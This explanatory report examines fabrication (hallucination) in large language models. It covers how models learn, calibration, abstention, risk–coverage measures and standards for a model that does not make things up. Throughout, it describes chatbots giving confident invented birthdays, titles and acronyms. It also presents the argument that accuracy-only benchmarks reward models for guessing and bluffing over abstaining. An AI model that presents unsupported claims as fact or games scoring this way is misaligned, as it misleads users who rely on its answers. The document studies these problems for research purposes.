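# Whether a language model that does not make things up can be built, and what would show it

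## What fabrication is and how a language model comes to produce it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but sometimes they produce made-up dates, quotations or book titles in the same confident prose as their correct answers. This is usually called hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for the core of the problem, in which a model presents specific content as fact without grounds for it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build a model that never fabricates, and about what would show that they had.

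OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who was one of them, and got three different titles. They asked for his birthday and got three different dates. All six answers were wrong. In the paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the three dates came from DeepSeek-V3, which was asked to give a date only if it knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The paper's three dissertation titles came from three separate chatbots, unlike those in the post. Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001, but OpenAI's ChatGPT dated it to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

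The dates in the wrong answers follow the requested format, and the titles sound like computer science. Only the content is wrong, and the way a model learns largely explains why.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word DEEPSEEK, for instance, may reach the model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

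p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Because the choice is partly random, one question can produce three different birthdays on three attempts.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion of them. Whatever the model has learned about Kalai is stored in the same numbers as its grammar, not in a table of facts with an entry for each person.

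Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. As OpenAI's post points out, no statement is labelled true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a good continuation is a date, whether or not the training data contained the right one.

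*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same research in *Nature*, gives another example. In November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers fit the initials because the pattern that acronyms follow recurs throughout the training data. The intended answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain, is an isolated fact that can't be inferred from a pattern. The researchers' proofs about base models start from facts of this kind.

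Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations in which an assistant responds well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, people or automatic graders score them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers can use either method to teach the model to abstain, which means to decline to answer or to reply "I don't know". Post-training reduces some errors, such as repeating common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still fabricate afterward largely because the usual scoring gives no credit for abstaining, while a guess might earn some.

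Whether a model should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right, so abstaining well depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are correct. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes measuring calibration by sorting answers into bands by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on bands that contain more answers. Base models are often well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that its confidence on multiple-choice questions tracked correctness closely before reinforcement learning and less closely after it.

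Good calibration does not by itself prevent fabrication. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to each of 365 possible birthdays. Its confidence in each date is exactly right, but if it answers anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid fabricating, it has to abstain when its confidence is low.

In the tests with Kalai's dissertation, the chatbots answered closed-book, from their parameters alone, without searching the web. A grounded answer draws on documents that the user supplies or the system retrieves, but the model still generates it token by token and can depart from the documents. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The system retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model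 answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people.

### The definition and its neighbours

Fabrication is specific content that a model presents as fact without support in what it learned or was given. The term applies to individual claims, meaning checkable statements within an answer, so one sentence can contain both a supported claim and a fabricated one. "Sometime in autumn" is much less specific than "30 September", and "I am not sure, but perhaps 30 September" does not present the date as fact.

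*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, gives a clear hypothetical example. A user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and a model replies that the shop is known for its unique collection of novels. Nothing in the training data or the question supports that claim.

The definition does not refer to truth, which separates fabrication from two errors that look just like it. A model that repeats a popular misconception has support for it in the web pages that make the same mistake. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, because that is what it learned, although by late 2024 the right answer was Paris. Bang and colleagues exclude both errors from hallucination, but Pesaranghader and Li would flag a model that gives the Bank of Canada's interest rate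 as 4.25% when the latest data show 5%, even if the cause is old training data. An outdated rate and an invented one are equally bad for a bank's customer, but they need different fixes, because fresher information corrects the outdated rate and does little for a model that makes up rates.

A slip in reasoning is also different from fabrication. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and got "2" or "3" each time. The prompt contained everything the model needed, but the model had trouble counting letters because it processes text as tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at one. Many researchers still count such slips as hallucinations. For example, *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), includes logically contradictory content in its definition. Reasoning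 can also contain fabrications. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that correctly recommends rejecting a mortgage application but cites a limit of 0.7 where the guidelines set 0.6. If the model had no source for 0.7, it fabricated the limit, and the correct recommendation hides the fabrication.

A summary is unfaithful if it departs from its source document, whatever the reason. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says that the company exceeded them and that its chief executive praised the strong performance. The praise is a fabrication, because neither the article nor anything else supports it. A summary can also be unfaithful without fabrication, by leaving out an important qualification or by adding a true fact that the model learned in training.

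A lie is an assertion of something the model represents as false. Like a fabrication, a lie lacks support, but the model contains information against it, whereas in a typical fabrication the model has little information either way. A lie and a fabrication may be worded identically, which is one reason researchers look for differences inside the model. Neither more knowledge nor better calibration would prevent lies.

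Fiction written on request is the easiest to separate from fabrication, since nobody presents it as fact. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exempt it, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also distinguishes creativity from hallucination. The shop Storyhouse would be a fabrication in a travel itinerary but not in a short story.

The definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can rarely inspect what a model learned. Bang and colleagues work around this with two approximations. They draw some questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most leading models have trained on it, and base others on things they invented, so that no training data could support an answer. Many obscure but real facts fall between these two cases, and with those a tester often cannot tell an unsupported claim from a badly remembered one.

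### Hard cases

If a model has no information about someone's birthday and guesses correctly, it has still fabricated the answer, because it had no more support for that date than for the other 364. A test that only checks truth will count the guess as a success. This hardly matters for birthdays, but it matters a great deal for yes-or-no questions, where about half of blind guesses will be correct. Asking the same question again sometimes exposes the guessing, as it did when a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

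A model may also fabricate a quotation by summarising a politician's position accurately and then putting the summary in quotation marks. The position has support, but the quotation marks add the claim that the politician used those words, which has no support.

The same reasoning applies when a model cites a real paper for something it does not say. A program that only checks whether references exist will pass the citation. The fabricated claim is that the paper reports the finding, and it remains fabricated even if the finding is true and appears in another paper. The one exception is when many authors have already miscited the paper in the same way, since the model may be repeating their mistake. Bang and colleagues give a related example in *HalluLens*, where a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, a model answers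 Paris. Bang and colleagues call this a hallucination even though Paris is correct, which makes sense because the question was about the document.

A test can mark a correct answer wrong because its answer key is out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2023 question set that lists China as the country with the most people. India has since overtaken it, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues took five widely used question sets, picked out the questions whose answers change over time, and searched the web for current answers. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions no longer matched. For the eight models they tried, between 8% and 24% of responses to the same questions were up to date but marked wrong. These shares apply only to the time-sensitive questions, and the search was right about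 90% of the time in a manual check. The figures are therefore rough, but they indicate that some of the responses counted as hallucinations are errors in the test.

### The dispute over terms

The word hallucination has changed meaning over time. Liu and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition at the time as content "that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source, the word also came to mean false statements about the world. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases for definitions in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) and found no consistent usage.

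Some also object to "hallucination" as a metaphor. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews some philosophers' argument that the model is indifferent to truth and so cannot be misperceiving it. Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that patients produce to fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of researchers in which about 40% preferred "fabrication".

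Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" for any confident wrong answer and divide hallucinations into two kinds. The error is a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under some other wording of the question, instruction or sampling setting, and a confabulation if it never does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a puzzle that asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. The distinction is useful because it separates missing knowledge from knowledge the model failed to apply. Both kinds can be fabrication, since a wrong date has no support even when the model's parameters contain the right one.

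These choices affect how many hallucinations a test records. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would record a hallucination because the answer contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would record a correct answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test should state what it treats as the truth, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Their own scheme still leaves out some fabrications. In the Freedonia example, they mark the population of two million as "unknown" rather than false, so it does not count as a hallucination, although the model had no support for it.

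A yes-or-no label also does not show how much an error matters. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, compares two mistakes in the summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not.

Kim and colleagues' results show how much a published figure can depend on a definition. They tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book questions and sorted the wrong answers by how the model responded to variations of each question. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressions of uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. When they added an instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know", confabulations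 fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, so hallucinations dropped from 98% of the errors to 68%. But under their rules, a confident wrong answer to the original question does not count as a hallucination if the model admits uncertainty on any of the variations and answers none of them correctly, even though a user who asked the original question would still have received the wrong answer.

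## What would count as success

A developer who announces a model that does not fabricate could mean several different things. There are six main candidates for a standard of success:

1. The model never makes a false claim, whatever the input.
2. It never makes a false claim within a stated domain, such as arithmetic or the contents of one company's manuals.
3. It makes fewer errors than a competent person doing the same work.
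4. It never answers when its confidence is below a stated threshold.
5. Every claim it makes traces back to a source that supports it.
6. Its error rate stays below a chosen bound, with a statistical guarantee.

### No false claims

A program that replies "I don't know" to every input never makes a false claim, so it meets the strictest standard on the list. Kalai and colleagues use this example to show that some models make no errors, assuming "I don't know" never counts as one. A program that only recites passages from an error-free text would also pass. Both programs are useless, so any sensible standard must also require the model to answer a reasonable share of questions.

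Requiring zero false claims is also different from requiring zero fabrication, since it would allow lucky guesses, which are fabricated but true, and rule out repeated misconceptions, which are false but not fabricated. For some inputs, whether the answer is false depends on facts outside the conversation. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A single false claim would prove that a model fails the standard, but no amount of testing could prove that it passes on every possible input.

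Limiting the standard to a domain makes it much more realistic. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It answers a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums, such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system makes no errors and has some use, but it is hardly a generative model because it can answer so little.

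A model that takes questions in any wording would also have to recognise when a question falls outside its domain. An assistant that never errs about drug doses for adults could still do harm if it answered a parent's question about a baby. A developer can make the standard as easy as they like by shrinking the domain, so success means little unless the developer names the domain before the test and people have real questions in it.

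### Errors and coverage

Researchers measure errors and usefulness together with tools from selective prediction, the study of systems that can decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970, which weighed the cost of a wrong classification against the cost of rejecting the case. Suppose a model faces N questions, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the rest. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the two standard measures:

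coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of questions that the model attempts, and selective risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those the model doesn't attempt. A model that always abstains has a coverage of zero and an error rate of zero, but its selective risk is undefined because it has given no answers.

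Kalai and colleagues published figures on OpenAI's website that show why the distinction matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model's error rate was about a third of the older one's, at almost the same accuracy. But it answered only 48% of the questions (its coverage), and 54% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk), compared with 76% of o4-mini's answers.

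Even this comparison isn't quite fair to o4-mini, which might also have done better if it had answered only the 48% of questions it was most confident about. The usual solution is to give each answer a confidence score and release only the answers that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher, lowers selective risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. A model trained to abstain often provides only one point on such a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares systems at matched coverage by adjusting the threshold of one until it answers as many questions as the other.

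Two curves can cross, in which case neither model is better overall. In this invented example, two models each face 100 questions and answer them in order of confidence, starting with the ones they are surest of:

| Questions answered | Wrong answers, model A | Selective risk, model A | Wrong answers, model B | Selective risk, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 8 | 16% | 3 | 6% |
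| 80 | 14 | 17.5% | 14 | 17.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 30 | 30% |

Model A gets more answers right when both models have to answer every question, but Model B's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. B is the better choice for a user who can accept a selective risk of 6%, because it can answer half the questions at that risk, while A is wrong 15% of the time even on the 20 questions it is most confident about. A is the better choice for a user who can accept 20%, because it can answer all the questions, while B can answer only about 83.

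A model's curve also depends on how the system measures confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares several measures on the same small model, Qwen-7B, including the average log-probability of the answer and self-checking, in which the model is asked to check its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, self-checking reduced selective risk at 80% coverage from 37% to 27%. With selective risk capped at 10%, it raised coverage from about 1% to 46%, although the model's knowledge hadn't changed. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, self-checking did worse than a third measure, the total log-probability, so a good curve on one test doesn't guarantee a good curve on another.

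### Confidence thresholds and hedged answers

Under the threshold standard, a successful model abstains when its confidence is too low. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and penalising wrong answers to match. Santosh Vempala, who worked on the research, said in a talk that the threshold could change with the context. A quiz night might call for 50% and a pharmacy for 99%.

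A well-calibrated model that answers only when it is more than 90% confident will still get up to 10% of its answers wrong. But most of those errors will not be fabrications, because a model with good reason to be 95% confident has support for its answer. Blind guesses would fall far below the threshold. A confidence threshold therefore fits the definition of fabrication better than a ban on false claims does.

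The weakness of this approach is that the model's confidence can be wrong. A model that assigned 95% to everything would never fall below the threshold. Kalai and colleagues propose an outside check, which they call behavioural calibration. Testers set several thresholds and compare the model's accuracy and errors at each, so the model never has to report a probability. If the model passes, its answers at the 75% threshold are right at least 75% of the time, and likewise for the other thresholds.

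Hedged answers are hard to count. If a model replies "I think it is 30 September" and the date is wrong, it has neither abstained nor presented the date as fact. If all hedged answers were exempt, a model could begin every sentence with "I think" and never fail, but treating every wrong one as an ordinary error would discourage it from sharing useful guesses.

One solution is to test whether the hedges are informative. With enough answers, testers can measure how often those that begin with "I think" are right and compare that rate with the threshold. A rate of 60% would pass at a threshold of 50% and fail at 90%. Answers without a hedge should be right more often than hedged ones.

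A hedge can also be accurate but useless, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that gives a birthday with 1/365 certainty. A less specific answer is often better. Their ideal is the most useful response in which the model has enough confidence, and when it has only partial information about a birthday, that may be "sometime in autumn".

### Claims with sources

Requiring a source for every claim directly tests whether each claim is supported. A lucky guess fails because no source backs it up, and users can check the sourced claims themselves. The standard suits answers based on supplied documents much better than answers from the model's memory. Even with documents, it has to allow for reasoning, since a model may correctly add two figures from a report that doesn't give the total. Sources can also be wrong or out of date.

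Sources can also contradict each other. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 50 questions each. For ten of the questions, two supplied sources gave contradictory answers and the right response was to abstain. One safeguard blocked answers with a low support score. The score was higher if the model repeated its answer on several attempts, gave a similar answer to a reworded question, and used words that appeared in the supplied text. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the safeguard still let through answers in seven of the ten contradictory cases, because the model picked one source and consistently used it. Each of these answers had a source, but the user would not have learned that another source contradicted it.

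Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all seven, but both models also refused one of the ten questions they could have answered. These are small numbers from old models, and matching words is a crude test of support. A claim can have a genuine source and still mislead the reader, so this standard needs a rule for conflicting evidence. The most useful rule would often be to report both versions.

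### Statistical guarantees

A statistical guarantee allows some errors but limits how many. The developer chooses a bound, such as a selective risk of 5%, and uses questions with known answers to find a confidence threshold that meets it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as meeting the risk limit while answering as many questions as possible. A limit alone would not be enough, because the model could meet it by answering almost nothing.

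The bound applies to an average, so the error rate on some topics can be much higher. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 800 about general topics and 200 about medicine. If 16 of the general answers and 34 of the medical ones are wrong, the overall selective risk is 5%, but it is 2% for general topics and 17% for medicine. A patient who relied on the 5% figure would be badly misled. A developer can set a separate bound for each group, but needs enough test questions in each. The guarantee also assumes that users' questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so it may not hold when people ask about something new.

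### The arithmetic of length

A model that does well on single claims can still do badly on long answers. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent. The chance that an answer of 50 claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 40%. For an answer of 10 claims it is just under 10%, and for a report of 200 claims it is 87%. To reduce the chance to 1% for an answer of 50 claims, the model could get only about one claim in 5,000 wrong.

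Real errors are often not independent. A model that invents a person may go on to invent the person's employer and publications. For a given share of false claims, this clustering means that fewer answers contain an error. If 1% of claims are false and each answer makes 50 claims, there is on average one false claim for every two answers. Half of all answers are then faulty if none contains more than one false claim, 10% if each faulty answer contains five, and 1% if every claim in a faulty answer is false.

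There is some evidence that hallucinations cluster in real conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 400 dialogues with two answers each, and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers and 40.8% of the dialogues. Both answers were faulty in 88 dialogues, compared with about 39 if the errors were independent. The simplest explanation is that some topics are harder than others. In this collection, answers about numbers and dates were wrong about 60% of the time. However, the study compares answers within a conversation, and claims within a single answer may cluster more or less.

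Published figures for long answers are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, gives 4.5% incorrect claims for gpt-5-thinking and about seven and a half claims per answer. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of answers would contain at least one. The chart gives 4.8%, but this counts only answers with a major error. Errors clustering in the same answers may explain part of the gap and minor errors the rest, but the chart does not show how much each contributes.

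Developers should publish both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers that contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives both figures for the company's 2026 models. A company that publishes only the first figure will make its model look much more reliable than it is for someone who needs a whole report to be right.

### What a developer would have to deliver

A test may cover a model alone or a product built around one that can also search the web, run calculations and block doubtful drafts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that answers with errors were 30% less common than with the previous model, in tests with a search tool and maximum reasoning effort. A customer who uses other settings may see a different rate.

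Most people use language models through products, so a product that doesn't fabricate would count as a success even if its model still fabricated when used without the rest of the product. Adding search isn't enough to achieve this. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model can still guess when a search finds nothing, and search does not help it count the letters in a word.

A research result can settle whether such a system is possible. With Hintsanen's combination of an instruction and a support score, for example, GPT-4o produced no hallucinations on the 50 questions. A public release is a harder test, because users ask things the researchers did not think of. One of the three prompt sets OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 consists of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors.

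OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. This is a large improvement, but a relative figure does not show how many errors remain, so it cannot establish that a model meets any of the six standards. OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult prompts, and it warns that the rates do not reflect ordinary use. A company would need absolute figures for the version and settings its customers get before it could claim to have delivered a model that does not fabricate.

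### The comparison with people

People also get things wrong and make things up. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in written exams. If a model makes fewer errors than the person who would otherwise do the work, using it may be an improvement even though it sometimes makes things up.

Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports remarks by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, at the company's developer conference in May 2025. Amodei said that it depended on the measure, but that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic defends AI despite hallucinations*, he was arguing that hallucinations do not prevent progress towards artificial general intelligence. His comparison with humans is plausible for many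 kinds of question, but he presented it as a suspicion rather than a measured result.

The kinds of error a model makes matter as much as its error rate. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 620 wrong answers from language models by type of error. Only one involved a mistyped Japanese character or a slip with digits, units or periods, which are typical mistakes in text written by people. The models more often replaced a name with another of the same kind, such as one former prime minister with another, or a number with another of the same length. Many of the wrong numbers came from a collection in which researchers had deliberately induced the errors, so the evidence on names is stronger. An editor used to catching typing slips could easily miss a plausible wrong name, so a model with the same error rate as a person could do more damage.

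A fair comparison would start with a sample of real work, such as replies to patients or summaries of court decisions. The model and people competent at that job would do the same tasks with the same documents and search tools. Both could answer "I don't know", and the people would have their normal working time. Graders who did not know which answers came from a model would check every claim and record how serious each error was. Both sides would have to answer the same share of the questions at similar length, since answering more questions in more detail creates more chances to be wrong. The result would apply only to that job.

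OpenAI's August 2026 update includes human scores for some of its laboratory tests, but none for factual errors. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22%, so a model could outscore them and still be wrong most of the time.

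## Why guessing pays

Researchers have found many ways to make language models fabricate less, but the models still fabricate. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that this is largely because of how researchers grade the models.

The argument has four premises:

1. The most influential tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.
2. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining.
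3. Developers choose their data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores.
4. A few extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

If all four hold, developers will tend to avoid methods that make a model abstain, because those methods lower its scores. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests, not just add new ones.

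If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that guesses blindly at 3,650 birthdays will therefore average about ten points more than one that abstains every time. The only exceptions are questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ, a test of social bias, has many of these, such as who planted a bomb when the only information given is that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene.

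Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests are not enough by comparing fabrication with a harmless habit, starting too many replies with "Certainly". A developer can stop that habit by adding one test for it, since the change barely affects any other score. But teaching a model to abstain can lower its score on every test that counts only right answers.

### The survey of leading tests

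Kalai and colleagues checked the first premise on ten tests from four popular leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tests included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics, repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to replies that do not help the user, and a 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly fabricated answer. Grading by language models can encourage bluffing in other tests too, because the graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

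Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but a well-calibrated model can still fabricate, as the birthday example showed.

The survey is small, and one of the four leaderboards had already stopped updating. It still supports the premise well, since companies cited these tests when they released models. The link to fabrication is weaker because several of the tests measure reasoning or programming, where a wrong answer is usually a mistake and not an invented fact. Those tests are relevant only if a model that learns to guess in mathematics also guesses about birthdays, which the survey did not examine.

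### A score that rewards abstention

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A tester who wants the model to answer only above a confidence threshold t therefore sets t = L / (1 + L), which gives

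L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2 points, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% sure of its answer would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. At a threshold of 50%, it would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

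Testers can get the same effect without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. At the 75% threshold, the model that is 60% sure would get 0.75 points for abstaining and an average of 0.6 for answering.

The rule changes the verdict on the two OpenAI models whose SimpleQA results appeared in the last section. The table applies it to the figures that Kalai and colleagues published, in points per 100 questions:

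| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (accuracy) | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong answers (error rate) | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 52 | 1 | 100 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The older model scores slightly higher than the newer one under ordinary scoring, but much lower under either penalty. With a penalty, both score lower than a model that gives no useful answers.

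Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exams have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the penalty in advance, which is why Kalai and colleagues want it stated in the question for models too. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is harsh, and a model that guesses more scores better when it is lenient. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it guesses and do well in both cases.

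For the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Without instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the models were told to guess because only right answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini's score rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini's initial score was lower because it guessed less often, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

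### An experiment with four leading models

The same paper tests whether ordinary scoring discourages a developer from adopting a useful safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the model abstains. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, at first without mentioning any scoring rule. The wrong-answer figures below were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

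| Model | Right answers, without → with safeguard | Wrong answers, without → with | Average score with a penalty of 1, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A company would reject the safeguard if it looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it if it subtracted a point for each error.

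When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the average score of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The models had been told the rule and still answered too often. Better scoring doesn't fix this overconfidence by itself, though it gives developers a reason to fix it.

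### Whether developers follow the scoreboards

The premise about developers' behaviour has the least direct evidence. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, from choosing data to choosing algorithms, but they offer no records of such decisions. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, so they knew one company well, but they also had an interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on the tests. One reader of The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, called the paper "a giant cope" for this reason.

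The public evidence that companies train their models for benchmark scores is indirect. Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam in its official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. Companies clearly care about these scores, but a company can advertise a score without having trained for it.

Accuracy scores are one of several pressures on developers, and a developer that cares enough about errors can resist the pressure to maximize them. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly below its predecessor's, and then presented the model's many abstentions as an improvement.

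There have been some signs of change since 2025. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record that Anthropic used a net score in 2026, with plus one for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. This is the rule with a threshold of 50%, but Anthropic chose it for its own evaluations, and no public leaderboard changed as a result. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is still often the headline figure for SimpleQA, against the intentions of the test's creators, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3. In November 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that grading models on their refusals as well as their answers had still not become standard practice.

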